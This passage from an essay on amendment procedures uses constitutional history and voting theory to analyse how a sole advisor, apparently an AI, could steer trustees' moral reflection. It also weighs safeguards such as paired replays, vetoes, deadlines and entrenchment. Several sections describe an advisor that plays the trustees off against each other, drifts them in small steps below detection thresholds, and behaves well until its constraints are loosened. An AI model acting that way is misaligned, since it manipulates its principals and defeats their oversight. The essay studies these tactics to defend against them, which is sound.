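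Amendments can also add up to something bad even when nobody disagrees. Kim Lane Scheppele, who studies constitutions at Princeton, named the political version of this in *The rule of law and the Frankenstate* (2013). A Frankenstate consists of provisions that are each reasonable but harmful in combination. Her main example is Hungary under Viktor Orbán, whose party won 53% of the vote in 2010 but 68% of the seats in parliament, more than the two thirds needed to amend the constitution.

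Orbán's government halved the number of seats, so it had to redraw every electoral district. Scheppele, in *Worst Practices and the Transnational Legal Order*, reports that the new districts varied in size by up to 25%, although a European advisory body on constitutional law recommends no more than 10%. Germany tolerated the same variation, which the government could cite in its defense, but Germany also fills half its seats from party lists, which brings each party's total into line with its national vote. Hungary instead copied an Italian rule that compensates the winner, and ended up with one of the least proportional systems in Europe.

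In *Autocratic Legalism* (2018), Scheppele makes a similar point about gerrymandering, drawing districts to favour one party. It is common in the United States, but the fifty states draw their own maps, districts must be nearly equal in size, and courts can review the worst cases. A government that combined American gerrymandering with German variation in district size could steal an election. In 2014, Orbán's party kept its two-thirds majority with a smaller share of the vote than before.

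All of these provisions would pass a check of whether each rule exists in some respectable democracy. But that check would not cover the rules Hungary left out, which kept the borrowed ones harmless in the countries they came from.

The trustees could make the same mistake. Suppose their baseline includes full-length readings and a long interview with an expert who defends each cause. One amendment replaces the readings with two-page summaries, which does little harm because the experts can fill in the rest. Another drops the interviews, which would do little harm if the readings were still complete. Many good seminars use short readings, and many others have no guest speakers. But with both amendments in force, nobody presents the long argument for helping later generations.

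Reviewing the amendments together takes less work than it may seem, because only one combination is in force, even though twenty amendments can be combined in more than a million ways. The reviewer can start with that combination and ask what the trustees would no longer hear under it. Finding out which amendments caused any omissions may take longer.

Hungary is an imperfect parallel because Orbán's party both proposed the changes and ratified them. The case shows that ordinary rules can be harmful together, but not that independent ratifiers would have missed the danger. The checklists misled mostly outside observers. The combination didn't make Orbán impossible to remove, since he lost the April 2026 election, but it has left a lot to repair. In *Gábor Attila Tóth and Ellen Hinsey in Dialogue*, the constitutional scholar Tóth describes the changes as "interconnected elements of an autocratic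 system". In the European Center for Populism Studies' 2026 interview *Prof. Scheppele’s Three Priorities for Hungary*, Scheppele called for immediate changes to the constitutional court, the wider system of judicial checks and the election law.

The problem extends beyond Hungary. In *How to Lose a Constitutional Democracy*, Huq and Ginsburg (2018) found that over the previous quarter-century, the risk of sudden democratic collapse had fallen while the risk of gradual erosion had risen sharply. They judged the constitutional safeguards against gradual erosion to be weak.

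The charge that rules are harmful in combination is easy to make, however. *European Frankenstein Constitutionalism* (2024) directs it at the European Union's own Court of Justice, arguing that the court has combined legal ideas of different origins into something that damages the whole. Reviewers could use the charge as an excuse to block any amendment, so a reviewer who objects to a combination should have to say which rules interact and what harm results, as Scheppele does for election law.

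### Asking what an amendment does to the whole

India's courts can judge amendments by their effect on the constitution as a whole. In *I.R. Coelho (Dead) by LRs. v. State of Tamil Nadu* (2007), the Supreme Court of India recounts how this approach developed. In 1967 the court had ruled that Parliament could not amend the constitution to curtail fundamental rights. Thirteen judges reconsidered that ruling in Kesavananda Bharati's case in 1973. They held, by seven votes to six, that Parliament could amend any article, including those on rights, as long as it did not alter the constitution's "basic structure". They upheld most of the amendments in dispute but struck down a clause that stopped courts from asking whether a law really served its stated policy.

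In 1975 a lower court set aside the election of India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, for corrupt practices. While her appeal was pending, Parliament amended the constitution to put her election beyond challenge, and the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to strike that down. The next year Parliament added a clause saying that its power to amend had no limits and that no court could question an amendment. The Supreme Court later held this clause void as well, so Parliament could not use its power to amend to remove the limits on that power.

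The 2007 case is closest to the trustees' problem. In 1951 Parliament created a list of laws, called the Ninth Schedule, that nobody could challenge for violating fundamental rights. It began with thirteen laws, all on land reform. Each addition changed the constitution only slightly, but the list eventually reached 284 laws, many of them unrelated to land. Nine judges concluded that the list was "no longer a mere exception" and ruled that courts could test any law added to it since the 1973 judgment against the basic structure.

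The Supreme Court of India also drew on an earlier judgment, which said that an amendment can't "transform the original into opposite of what it is" and that judges should compare the two. This is the right comparison for the trustees, because the original stays the same however many amendments pass. However, the court still examines each law separately. A long series of additions could pass this test if each did only slight damage, so the trustees would also need to examine the combined effect.

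Applying the doctrine takes much more judgment than checking whether a rule appears on an approved list, because the reviewer must decide what belongs to the basic structure. The Indian constitution doesn't list its basic features, and six of the thirteen judges in 1973 did not accept that the limit existed. A reviewer with this much discretion could steer the trustees by deciding which amendments go too far. The trustees could reduce this danger by writing down at the start what their procedure is for. For instance, they might agree that every cause should get its best case heard and that no rule should make it harder to reopen a question.

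### Measuring drift by replaying old questions

A reviewer also needs to find out whether the amendments have moved the trustees' conclusions. One way is to work through a set of moral questions twice, once under the baseline and once under the current rules. If the answers differ in a consistent way, the rules have caused drift.

Small amounts of drift are very hard to detect without such a replay. Suppose the conclusion is the percentage of the bequest that goes to farm animals, and drift raises it by 0.1 percentage points per amendment. The conclusion also changes for innocent reasons, as the trustees read new things, have good and bad discussions, and adopt rules with unintended side effects. Say these innocent changes average zero, with a standard deviation, or typical size, of 1 point per amendment.

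Movements in one direction add up, so the drift after *n* amendments is 0.1*n*. Innocent movements partly cancel out. If they are independent, their variances add, and their total has a standard deviation of √*n*. Suppose the trustees investigate when the drift reaches three standard deviations, a level that innocent variation would exceed in that direction about once in 740 times. The drift reaches that level when 0.1*n* = 3√*n*, which gives √*n* = 30 and *n* = 900. The drift is then 90 points, enough to take the animals' share from 5% to 95%.

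Paired replays detect drift after far fewer amendments. Both runs use the same opening opinions, readings and news, so most of the innocent variation affects them equally and drops out when the reviewer compares them. If this cuts the standard deviation to 0.2 points for each amendment, the drift reaches the trustees' threshold of three standard deviations when 0.1*n* = 3 × 0.2 × √*n*. Then √*n* = 6, so this happens after 36 amendments, when the drift totals 3.6 points.

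| Amendments | Total drift | Drift in standard deviations, without replays | Drift in standard deviations, with paired replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 3.6 points | 0.6 | 3 |
| 100 | 10 points | 1 | 5 |
| 900 | 90 points | 3 | 15 |

In general, if each amendment moves the conclusion by *d* and the innocent variation is *s*, the drift reaches the line after (3*s*/*d*)² amendments and totals 9*s*²/*d*. Cutting the variation to a fifth therefore divides both figures by 25. But a patient advisor can cause more drift before reaching the line by taking smaller steps. If it moved the conclusion by 0.05 points at a time, the drift would reach the line under paired replays after 144 amendments and total 7.2 points. Even at the line, innocent variation would hide the drift about half the time, because it is as likely to reduce the measured total as to increase it.

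The calculation depends heavily on the amendments' innocent effects being independent. If the innocent effects of any two amendments have a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because the same drafter likes short documents, innocent variation grows almost as fast as the drift. Even with paired replays, the drift would never exceed about 1.6 standard deviations, however many amendments passed. The trustees would want to know about a habit that moved their conclusions this far, but they couldn't tell from the replay alone whether it was a habit or a preference. To find out, they would need to compare advisors with different leanings.

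Single amendments with large effects are much easier to catch. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, for example, the order of the trolley cases made a difference of 21 percentage points. A replay with about ninety people in each order would put a gap of that size three standard errors from zero.

The advisor must not run the replay, because whoever runs it chooses the questions and reports the answers. An advisor that knew the questions could write amendments that kept the answers to those questions the same but changed the answers to others. A reviewer picked by the trustees should choose the questions, keep them from the advisor and use some new ones in each review.

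The reviewer also has to decide who answers the questions. The trustees can't start afresh, so the reviewer would need either similar groups of people or AI models of the trustees. Groups of people vary more than the models do, which makes small drifts harder to see. The models may not respond to a rule as the trustees would, and the advisor shouldn't supply them.

### Moral progress also looks like drift

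A serious objection is that a replay would flag moral progress as well as steering, because a man who gradually stops approving of slavery also moves steadily in one direction.

Past generations would have voted down many of the changes that we now call progress. Britain extended the vote in stages between 1832 and 1928, and each reform changed who had a say in the next. If the small minority who could vote before 1832 had been asked to choose between their own system and a vote for every adult, they would surely have kept their own. The reforms were like a series of amendments in which each one makes the next easier to pass, and a final vote by the original electorate would have stopped them.

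The Ninth Schedule raises the same difficulty. Parliament created it after a court had struck down a land reform law for violating the constitution, while landowners were challenging other such laws. A reviewer loyal to every part of the original text would have sided with the landowners. The basic structure doctrine avoided this partly because the deciding judge in 1973 held that the right to property was not part of the basic structure. Parliament removed that right from the list of fundamental rights in 1978. So a review that protects only a few central features can leave room for large moral changes, but somebody has to choose those features, and people with bad values may choose the wrong ones.

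Paired replays answer part of the objection. Both runs include the same facts and arguments, so if a new discovery about insects changed the trustees' minds, it affects both runs and doesn't count as drift. But good rules are supposed to help people learn more from the reasons already available. If a slaveholding society had adopted a rule that everyone must listen to enslaved people before forming a view, its conclusions might have changed enormously. A replay would have correctly attributed the whole change to the rule, even though the amendment was a great improvement.

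The trustees might try to solve the problem by choosing who judges the result. They could ask what they would have said at the start, perhaps using models of their earlier selves, or they could vote as they are now.

| Who judges the amendments | Real moral progress | Steering that has changed the trustees' standards |
|---|---|---|
| The trustees as they were | Likely to reject it | Likely to reject it |
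| The trustees as they are now | Likely to approve it | Likely to approve it |

Neither the earlier trustees nor the later ones can tell whether their differences come from learning or from loss. The earlier trustees don't know what the later ones have learned, and the later ones may have lost something that the earlier ones were right to value. Ana, for example, gradually gave up listening to objections, but she ended up content with her new rules and would have voted for them over the baseline.

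### Explanation and delay

The best reply is that a worrying review should lead to an explanation and a delay, without automatically cancelling the amendments. Suppose a replay shows that the rules have moved the trustees 3.6 points towards farm animals. The reviewer would try to find out which amendments caused the shift, and the advisor would have to explain why those amendments improve the trustees' reflection. Someone else would make the best case for the baseline. After a few weeks, the trustees would decide whether to keep the amendments.

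Constitutions offer models for this. *Autocratic Legalism* notes that amendment rules often include time delays, and cites the legal scholar Mark Tushnet's distinction between strong and weak judicial review. Parliament can override the court's decision under weak review but not under strong review. The basic structure doctrine is strong review, while explanation and delay would be closer to weak review.

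An explanation can help the trustees tell learning from steering, because real progress usually has reasons that people can examine. The obvious reason for the rule about listening to enslaved people is that they know things about slavery that slaveholders don't. A person could accept this reason before knowing where the rule would lead. The trustees have much less reason to trust an amendment if the only argument for it is that it produces better conclusions by their current standards. They could ask for an explanation that their earlier selves would have understood, even if those selves would not have agreed.

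This reply removes the guarantee that made the last vote attractive. If losing to z means only that the trustees must wait and think again, w could still survive. If more proposals can follow the delay, each trustee again has to consider where a refusal would lead, which is how the advisor got w approved. The advisor could also wait out any delay. And if its amendments have already changed what the trustees find convincing, they may sincerely accept a bad explanation.

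Delaying amendments also holds up the good ones, and in the slaveholding society people would have suffered in the meantime. A patient opponent of reform could prevent any change at all by repeatedly demanding explanations.

The trustees can limit what they give up by treating the two kinds of review differently. A final vote comparing the amended rules with the baseline can be binding as long as the present trustees cast it, because they can then take into account what they have learned. This vote prevents the advisor from exploiting their disagreements to reach w. Drift in their conclusions should lead only to explanation and delay, since the amount of drift doesn't show whether they were right to change their minds. But if the advisor has changed all three trustees' standards in the same direction, they may not notice anything wrong even with both measures in place.

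## Vote thresholds, deadlines and rules that cannot be changed

Cumulative review deals with amendments that have already passed. Constitutions also have safeguards to keep bad amendments from passing, usually a larger required majority, a delay or a ban on changing certain rules. The trustees could adopt any of these, but some are less effective against a sole proposer than their reputation suggests. A deadline strengthens the proposer, even though it seems like a sensible way to prevent endless amending.

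### Larger majorities

The trustees already need two votes out of three, so their only stricter option is unanimity. A larger board could set a threshold in between. Suppose nine trustees each have 200 minutes of study for a favourite cause, and an amendment needs eight votes. The advisor can then pass an amendment without one trustee's vote. It takes all 200 minutes from that trustee, gives one minute to each of the other eight, and keeps 192 for its briefing. At the next vote it does the same to another trustee. After nine votes it has done this to every trustee once, and together they have 36 of their original 1,800 minutes left.

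Ali and colleagues prove that this works whenever a proposer can shift benefits from one voter to another, even if the voters foresee the whole plan. If an amendment needs *q* votes out of *n*, the proposer can do without the support of *n* − *q* voters in each round. It can therefore take everything in at most *n*/(*n* − *q*) rounds, rounded up.

| Votes needed, out of nine | Trustees the advisor can strip at each vote | Votes that are enough for it to take everything |
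|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 |
| 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 9 | 0 | the theorem doesn't apply |

Raising the threshold from five votes to six does not help the trustees, and raising it to eight only slows the advisor down. The delay helps somewhat if time is short. If only six votes could be held before the money had to be paid out, three of the nine trustees would keep their time, though the advisor would already have 1,167 minutes.

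When the advisor can't shift benefits so freely, requiring a larger majority may give more protection, because the advisor has to find a change that more people prefer at every step and may run out of such changes.

### Vetoes

The theorem does not cover rules that give anyone a veto. If all three trustees had to approve each amendment in the example with four rule sets, the advisor could not make even its first change. Ana likes the baseline, z, best, so she would refuse y and every rule set after it.

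A veto for one person protects only that person. Suppose three trustees have 600 minutes each, and an amendment needs votes from Ana and one other trustee. The advisor's first amendment gives Ana and Ben one more minute each and takes all of Chloe's time. Its second gives Ana and Chloe one more minute each and takes all of Ben's. Ana ends up with 602 minutes, Chloe with one and Ben with none.

Giving every trustee a veto stops the advisor from playing them off against each other, but it doesn't prevent amendments whose effects they misjudge, such as the two-page limit, which all three approved. Nor does it stop the advisor from taking advantage of bad current rules, as the advisor could with Ana's briefings. A veto also protects whatever rules are in force. If the trustees had started with y, Chloe could have kept it for ever, although Ana and Ben both prefer x.

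### When a higher threshold makes rules less secure

Anesi and Seidmann (2014), in *Bargaining over an endogenous agenda*, show that requiring a larger majority to change rules does not always make them more stable, although people usually assume it does. They study committees that keep amending a policy until nobody can or wants to change it further, with no final vote. The European Union's Council of Ministers reaches more than 80% of its decisions without a final vote.

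In one of their examples, six voters choose among four policies, A, B, C and D. Five prefer A to B, and five prefer C to D. Four prefer D to A, and four prefer B to C. A and C tie, as do B and D.

Suppose B is in force and a change needs four votes. Five people would like to move to A, but four could then replace A with D, and only three people prefer D to B. So the group may well stay at B. If the threshold rises to five, those four can no longer replace A with D, so moving to A is safe and five people vote for it. The stricter rule has made B less secure, because it removed the risk of ending up at D that had kept people from voting for A.

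The example is special, and Anesi and Seidmann also describe conditions under which the usual assumption holds. Still, the example shows that when the trustees judge a threshold, they have to consider both how hard it makes the next amendment and which later amendments it rules out.

A high vote threshold also offers little protection if a smaller majority can lower it. Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, give an example from California, where school bonds and taxes needed two thirds of the vote. In 2000, Proposition 39 lowered this to 55%. The ballot measure needed only a simple majority and passed with 53.4%, less than the new threshold.

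Barbera and Jackson call a constitution self-stable if the people living under it would not vote to change its ordinary voting rule. They show that many societies have no self-stable constitution that uses the same threshold for ordinary decisions and for changing that threshold, and they call such constitutions "dangerously simplistic". Suppose the trustees require unanimity to change the study hours, but two of them can change that requirement. The advisor will then try to change the requirement first, because it needs only two trustees who find unanimity tiresome.

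### Why a known last vote helps the proposer

With three votes left, the advisor could get w, its favourite of the four rule sets, from any starting point. Ali and colleagues compare this with a process that has no deadline and ends only when the advisor leaves the current rules alone or loses a vote. Without a deadline, an advisor that starts from z gets only y, which gives it one hour of briefing instead of three.

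To see why, we can take the four rule sets in turn:

- **From w**, the advisor has what it wants and leaves the rules alone.
- **From x**, it proposes w. Ana and Chloe prefer w to x, so w passes.
- **From y**, it would like x, but everyone knows that x leads to w. Ben and Chloe prefer y to w, so they refuse, and y stays.
- **From z**, the trustees refuse x for the same reason, since all three prefer z to w. They accept y, because Ben and Chloe prefer it to z and know that it will last.

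| Rules in force | One vote left | Three votes left | No fixed end |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | y | w | y |
| y | x | w | y |
| x | w | w | w |
| w | w | w | w |

A deadline helps the advisor by letting it make an offer it can't reopen. If y is in force at the last vote, Ana and Ben can safely accept x, because no time remains to replace x with w. All the advisor's earlier successes depend on what the trustees expect to happen at that last vote. Without a last vote, the advisor can't promise to stop at x, so the trustees refuse to start. Ali and colleagues prove that, with a finite number of options and no ties in anyone's preferences, a proposer never does worse with several votes and a deadline than with a single vote, and never does better without a deadline than with a single vote.

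Diermeier and Fong (2011), in *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*, explain the same effect as voters protecting each other. In their example, three legislators divide ten dollars. The first makes all the proposals and needs one other vote to pass them. The current division is 3, 3 and 4. If they vote only once, he proposes 7, 3 and 0, and the second legislator accepts because she loses nothing. If he is very likely to be able to propose again, she refuses, because once the third legislator has nothing left to lose, he won't oppose a proposal that takes her three dollars as well. The proposer then has to settle for 4, 3 and 3.

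This protection depends on voters looking several steps ahead and on money coming in whole dollars. Diermeier and Fong also mention other equilibria, in which the proposer varies its offers at random and eventually gets everything, but these disappear if the group must first vote on whether to discuss a proposal. In *Dynamic Bargaining and External Stability with Veto Players*, Anesi and Duggan (2015) found that randomising makes essentially no difference in a closely related model, so these equilibria may require voters who are indifferent between offers. The trustees could adopt the preliminary vote anyway, since it would be little trouble.

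Amending without a fixed end also complicates the case for letting the trustees make counter-proposals, because gaining the right to propose can leave a member worse off. In one of Anesi and Seidmann's examples, the current rules, A, are one member's favourite. A majority prefers B, the rules she likes least, but doesn't adopt them because the sole proposer would then replace B with C, which most members like less than A. If she gains the right to propose, she would replace C with D. A majority prefers B to D, so it would no longer let the proposer replace B with C. The majority can then adopt B without losing it to C, and it does.

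### Reflection that has to end by a certain date

Many reflection procedures can't go on indefinitely. If the trustees have to pay out the bequest by the end of next year, everyone knows that no amendment can come later. Closing the rules to amendment a month earlier doesn't help, because it only brings the last vote forward.

They could keep the deadline but take the last word away from the advisor, through a counter-proposal or a binding vote against the baseline.

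Alternatively, they could make the end of amending unpredictable. Ali and colleagues note that the model with no fixed end also describes a process that has a small chance of stopping after each vote. The trustees could draw lots after every vote, with a 5% chance that the rules then close for good. The chance that the rules would still be open after 100 votes is about 0.6%, so the payout date would probably have little influence on the early votes. But nobody must be able to predict the draw, because a proposer that can shift benefits freely and needs only a simple majority can take everything if it learns the date three votes ahead. A random end may also come just before an amendment the trustees badly need.

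The trustees should pay particular attention when an advisor urges a deadline. Ali and colleagues point out that a proposer can gain by creating a "crisis", or by tying its proposal to an existing deadline, such as the one set by the limit on government debt. The advisor might argue that every month of discussion leaves people in poverty for another month. This may be true, and a good reason to pay out the money sooner, but the trustees can do that without giving the advisor a known last vote on the rules. They would do best to fix the payout date at the start, before anyone can tell whom it favours.

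### Waiting periods

If there is a deadline, a waiting period between votes limits how many can take place. Suppose the trustees have a year and must wait at least six months between the end of one vote and the start of the next. They can then hold at most two votes, and an advisor that starts from z gets x instead of w. A waiting period works well with a high threshold. If eight members of the board of nine must agree, the advisor needs a series of nine votes, and a waiting period can prevent it from getting that many.

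A patient advisor loses little by waiting if the reflection has no fixed end, but the delay still gives the trustees time to study an amendment, consult an outsider and notice which views they no longer hear.

The trustees would do better to put the wait between approving an amendment and bringing it into force, and to vote again at the end of the wait. They would still be living under the old rules at the second vote, so they would judge the amendment by the standards those rules had given them. A longer wait between one amendment and the next would have helped the advisor in Ana's case. She cut her time for objections one hour at a time, and the months between amendments changed her standards.

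### Expiry dates

An amendment with an expiry date lapses unless the trustees renew it. This puts the burden on whoever wants to keep the change, which helps if people tend to leave things as they are.

An expiry date can win votes for an amendment that then becomes permanent. Ali and colleagues mention the tax cuts that the US Congress passed in 2001 and 2003, which were due to lapse in 2010. Senator Dianne Feinstein called the expiry dates "critical to my decision to support this legislation", because Congress could reconsider the cuts. Before the cuts lapsed, Congress extended them to 2012. This doesn't show that the expiry dates failed, since Congress did reconsider. But by then, letting the cuts lapse meant raising people's taxes, which is harder to vote for than refusing a cut.

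Renewal easily becomes routine when there is a lot to renew. If forty amendments lapse each year and each takes two hours to check, the trustees face eighty hours of work to keep rules they are used to. They will be tempted to renew them all in a single vote on a list the advisor has drawn up. The expiry dates would then only give the advisor a regular opportunity to slip in something new. The trustees could instead put expiry dates only on the few amendments whose effects they are least sure of and, when one comes up for renewal, hear the case for the old rule first.

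When an amendment lapses, the rule it replaced should also take effect again, so that the trustees aren't left without a rule if they refuse to renew the amendment.

### Rules that protect themselves

The strongest protection is to entrench a rule, which makes it harder or impossible to amend. Suber's *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself* shows how easily this can go wrong.

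New Mexico's constitution has an article on amendments. Section 1 describes how the legislature proposes them, and section 5 allows changes to section 1 only through a constitutional convention. But section 5 doesn't apply to itself. In 1970 the state's attorney general gave the opinion that an ordinary amendment could repeal it. Anyone who wanted to change section 1 without a convention could therefore repeal section 5 first. Attempts to do so failed in 1965, 1970 and 1971, but only because they didn't win enough support.

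The state had arguably already changed section 1 by another route. Section 1 let the legislature propose amendments at any regular session. In 1964 an ordinary amendment to a different article limited the legislature in even-numbered years to a list of subjects that did not include constitutional amendments. An attorney general concluded that this had changed section 1, although no convention had met. His successor disagreed, arguing that "regular" sessions had always meant those in odd-numbered years. The legislature still proposed eight amendments in 1970, and the successor doubted that a court would strike them down if the voters approved them.

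Suber admits that a few conflicting opinions from attorneys general are weak evidence of what the law is, but they do show what the trustees would have to guard against. Suppose the trustees adopt a rule that only a trustee may propose changes to the ratification process, and a second rule that the first can be changed only by unanimous vote. Two trustees could repeal the second rule and then the first, so changing the second rule must also require a unanimous vote.

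Entrenchment also has to cover indirect changes. An amendment that redefined "approve" as "not object within two days" would leave the text of every entrenched rule intact, but silence would then count as ratification. Someone other than the advisor must decide when an ordinary amendment changes the effect of an entrenched rule in this way.

Even a rule that protects itself can be changed. Suber argues that courts typically approve changes to such rules because what people accept counts for more than the text. This weakness is smaller here than it may seem, because the trustees would have to agree openly to ignore an entrenched rule. An advisor that works through harmless-looking amendments would find that much harder to arrange than another change to the study hours.

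### Which rules to entrench

Few rules should be made unchangeable. A rule is a good candidate if losing it would make later mistakes hard to correct, it doesn't favour any moral conclusion, and it is simple enough that anyone can see when an amendment breaks it. The rules about who ratifies amendments, what they see and how long they have to decide all qualify, as do a rule that keeps the baseline on record and one that lets any trustee reopen a question.

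The number of study hours, the order of the questions and the way to weigh moral theories don't meet the standard for rules that cannot be changed, because people learn about these as they reflect and any fixed choice would favour some conclusions. A minimum time for hearing objections is a harder case. Fixing it may tilt the result slightly, but Ana's experience suggests that people who have given it up won't ask for it back.

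For most of these rules, making amendment harder seems better than banning it entirely, but it shouldn't be too hard. Suber notes that people's failure to amend a constitution is evidence of their consent only if they could have amended it without too much difficulty. If one trustee can block every change, the survival of a rule no longer shows that the others accept it.

### Good changes that people are afraid to make

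The trustees refused x because of what would follow. That stopped the advisor at y, but people can refuse good changes for the same reason.

Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin (2012) study this in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*. In their leading example, an elite rules an absolute monarchy. Both the elite and the middle class would be better off under a constitutional monarchy. But the middle class would then use its new power to introduce full democracy, which the elite likes least. If the elite cares enough about the future, it therefore keeps the absolute monarchy.

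The trustees could easily end up in this position. Suppose all three would reflect better with two new members who know a lot about farm animals. Together with Ben, the newcomers would have three votes out of five and could eliminate the time for the other two causes. So Ana and Chloe refuse to admit them, even if the newcomers have no such plan.

Entrenchment helps here because making a few rules hard to change may make people more willing to change the rest. If an entrenched rule guaranteed each cause at least five hours, for example, Ana and Chloe could admit the new members without much risk. Thresholds and vetoes offer less of this advantage because they make good amendments as well as bad ones harder to pass.

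### Frozen rules and steerable rules

Every protection in this section makes it more likely that the trustees will keep a mistaken rule. How much protection a rule should get depends on how likely it is to be wrong, how likely someone is to exploit it, and how much harm each would do. Some invented numbers show how the right amount can differ from rule to rule.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the trustees have chosen the wrong ratification rule, and that keeping a wrong rule would do 10 units of harm. If they can amend the rule by the ordinary procedure, they will fix any mistake, but there is a 5% chance that the advisor will use an amendment to steer them, which would do 50 units of harm. The expected harm is 0.2 × 10 = 2 units if they make the rule unchangeable and 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 units if they allow ordinary amendments. If a harder amendment procedure still let them fix three quarters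 of their mistakes and cut the chance of steering to 1%, the expected harm would be (0.2 × 0.25 × 10) + (0.01 × 50) = 1 unit.

The study hours are much more likely to need changing, say 80%, and steering through them would cost less, say 20 units.

| Expected loss | Frozen | Harder route | Ordinary route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ratifies | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Study hours | 8 | 2.2 | 1 |

Nobody knows the real numbers, and there are considerations on both sides. One in favour of protection is that an advisor with a preference will deliberately look for whichever rule is easiest to exploit, whereas honest mistakes are scattered across the rules. Steering may also be harder to notice afterwards if it has changed the trustees' standards.

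But a mistaken rule that cannot be changed can also keep people from discovering the mistake. If a slaveholding society had entrenched a rule against hearing enslaved people, that rule would have kept members from learning why it was wrong. The people who write the first rules also know less than those who will live under them later. This matters more when the reflection lasts longer and affects more people. A board with six months to spend a bequest can tolerate an imperfect rule, but such a rule could do enormous harm in a procedure meant to guide humanity for centuries.

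The trustees could start with strict rules and relax them as the advisor earns their trust. They would need evidence of its aims besides its good behaviour, because an advisor that wanted looser rules would have reason to behave well until it got them. The trustees should also write the strict rules themselves. If the advisor drafted the entrenched rules at the start, it could steer everything that follows with a single amendment, which would then be hard to reverse.
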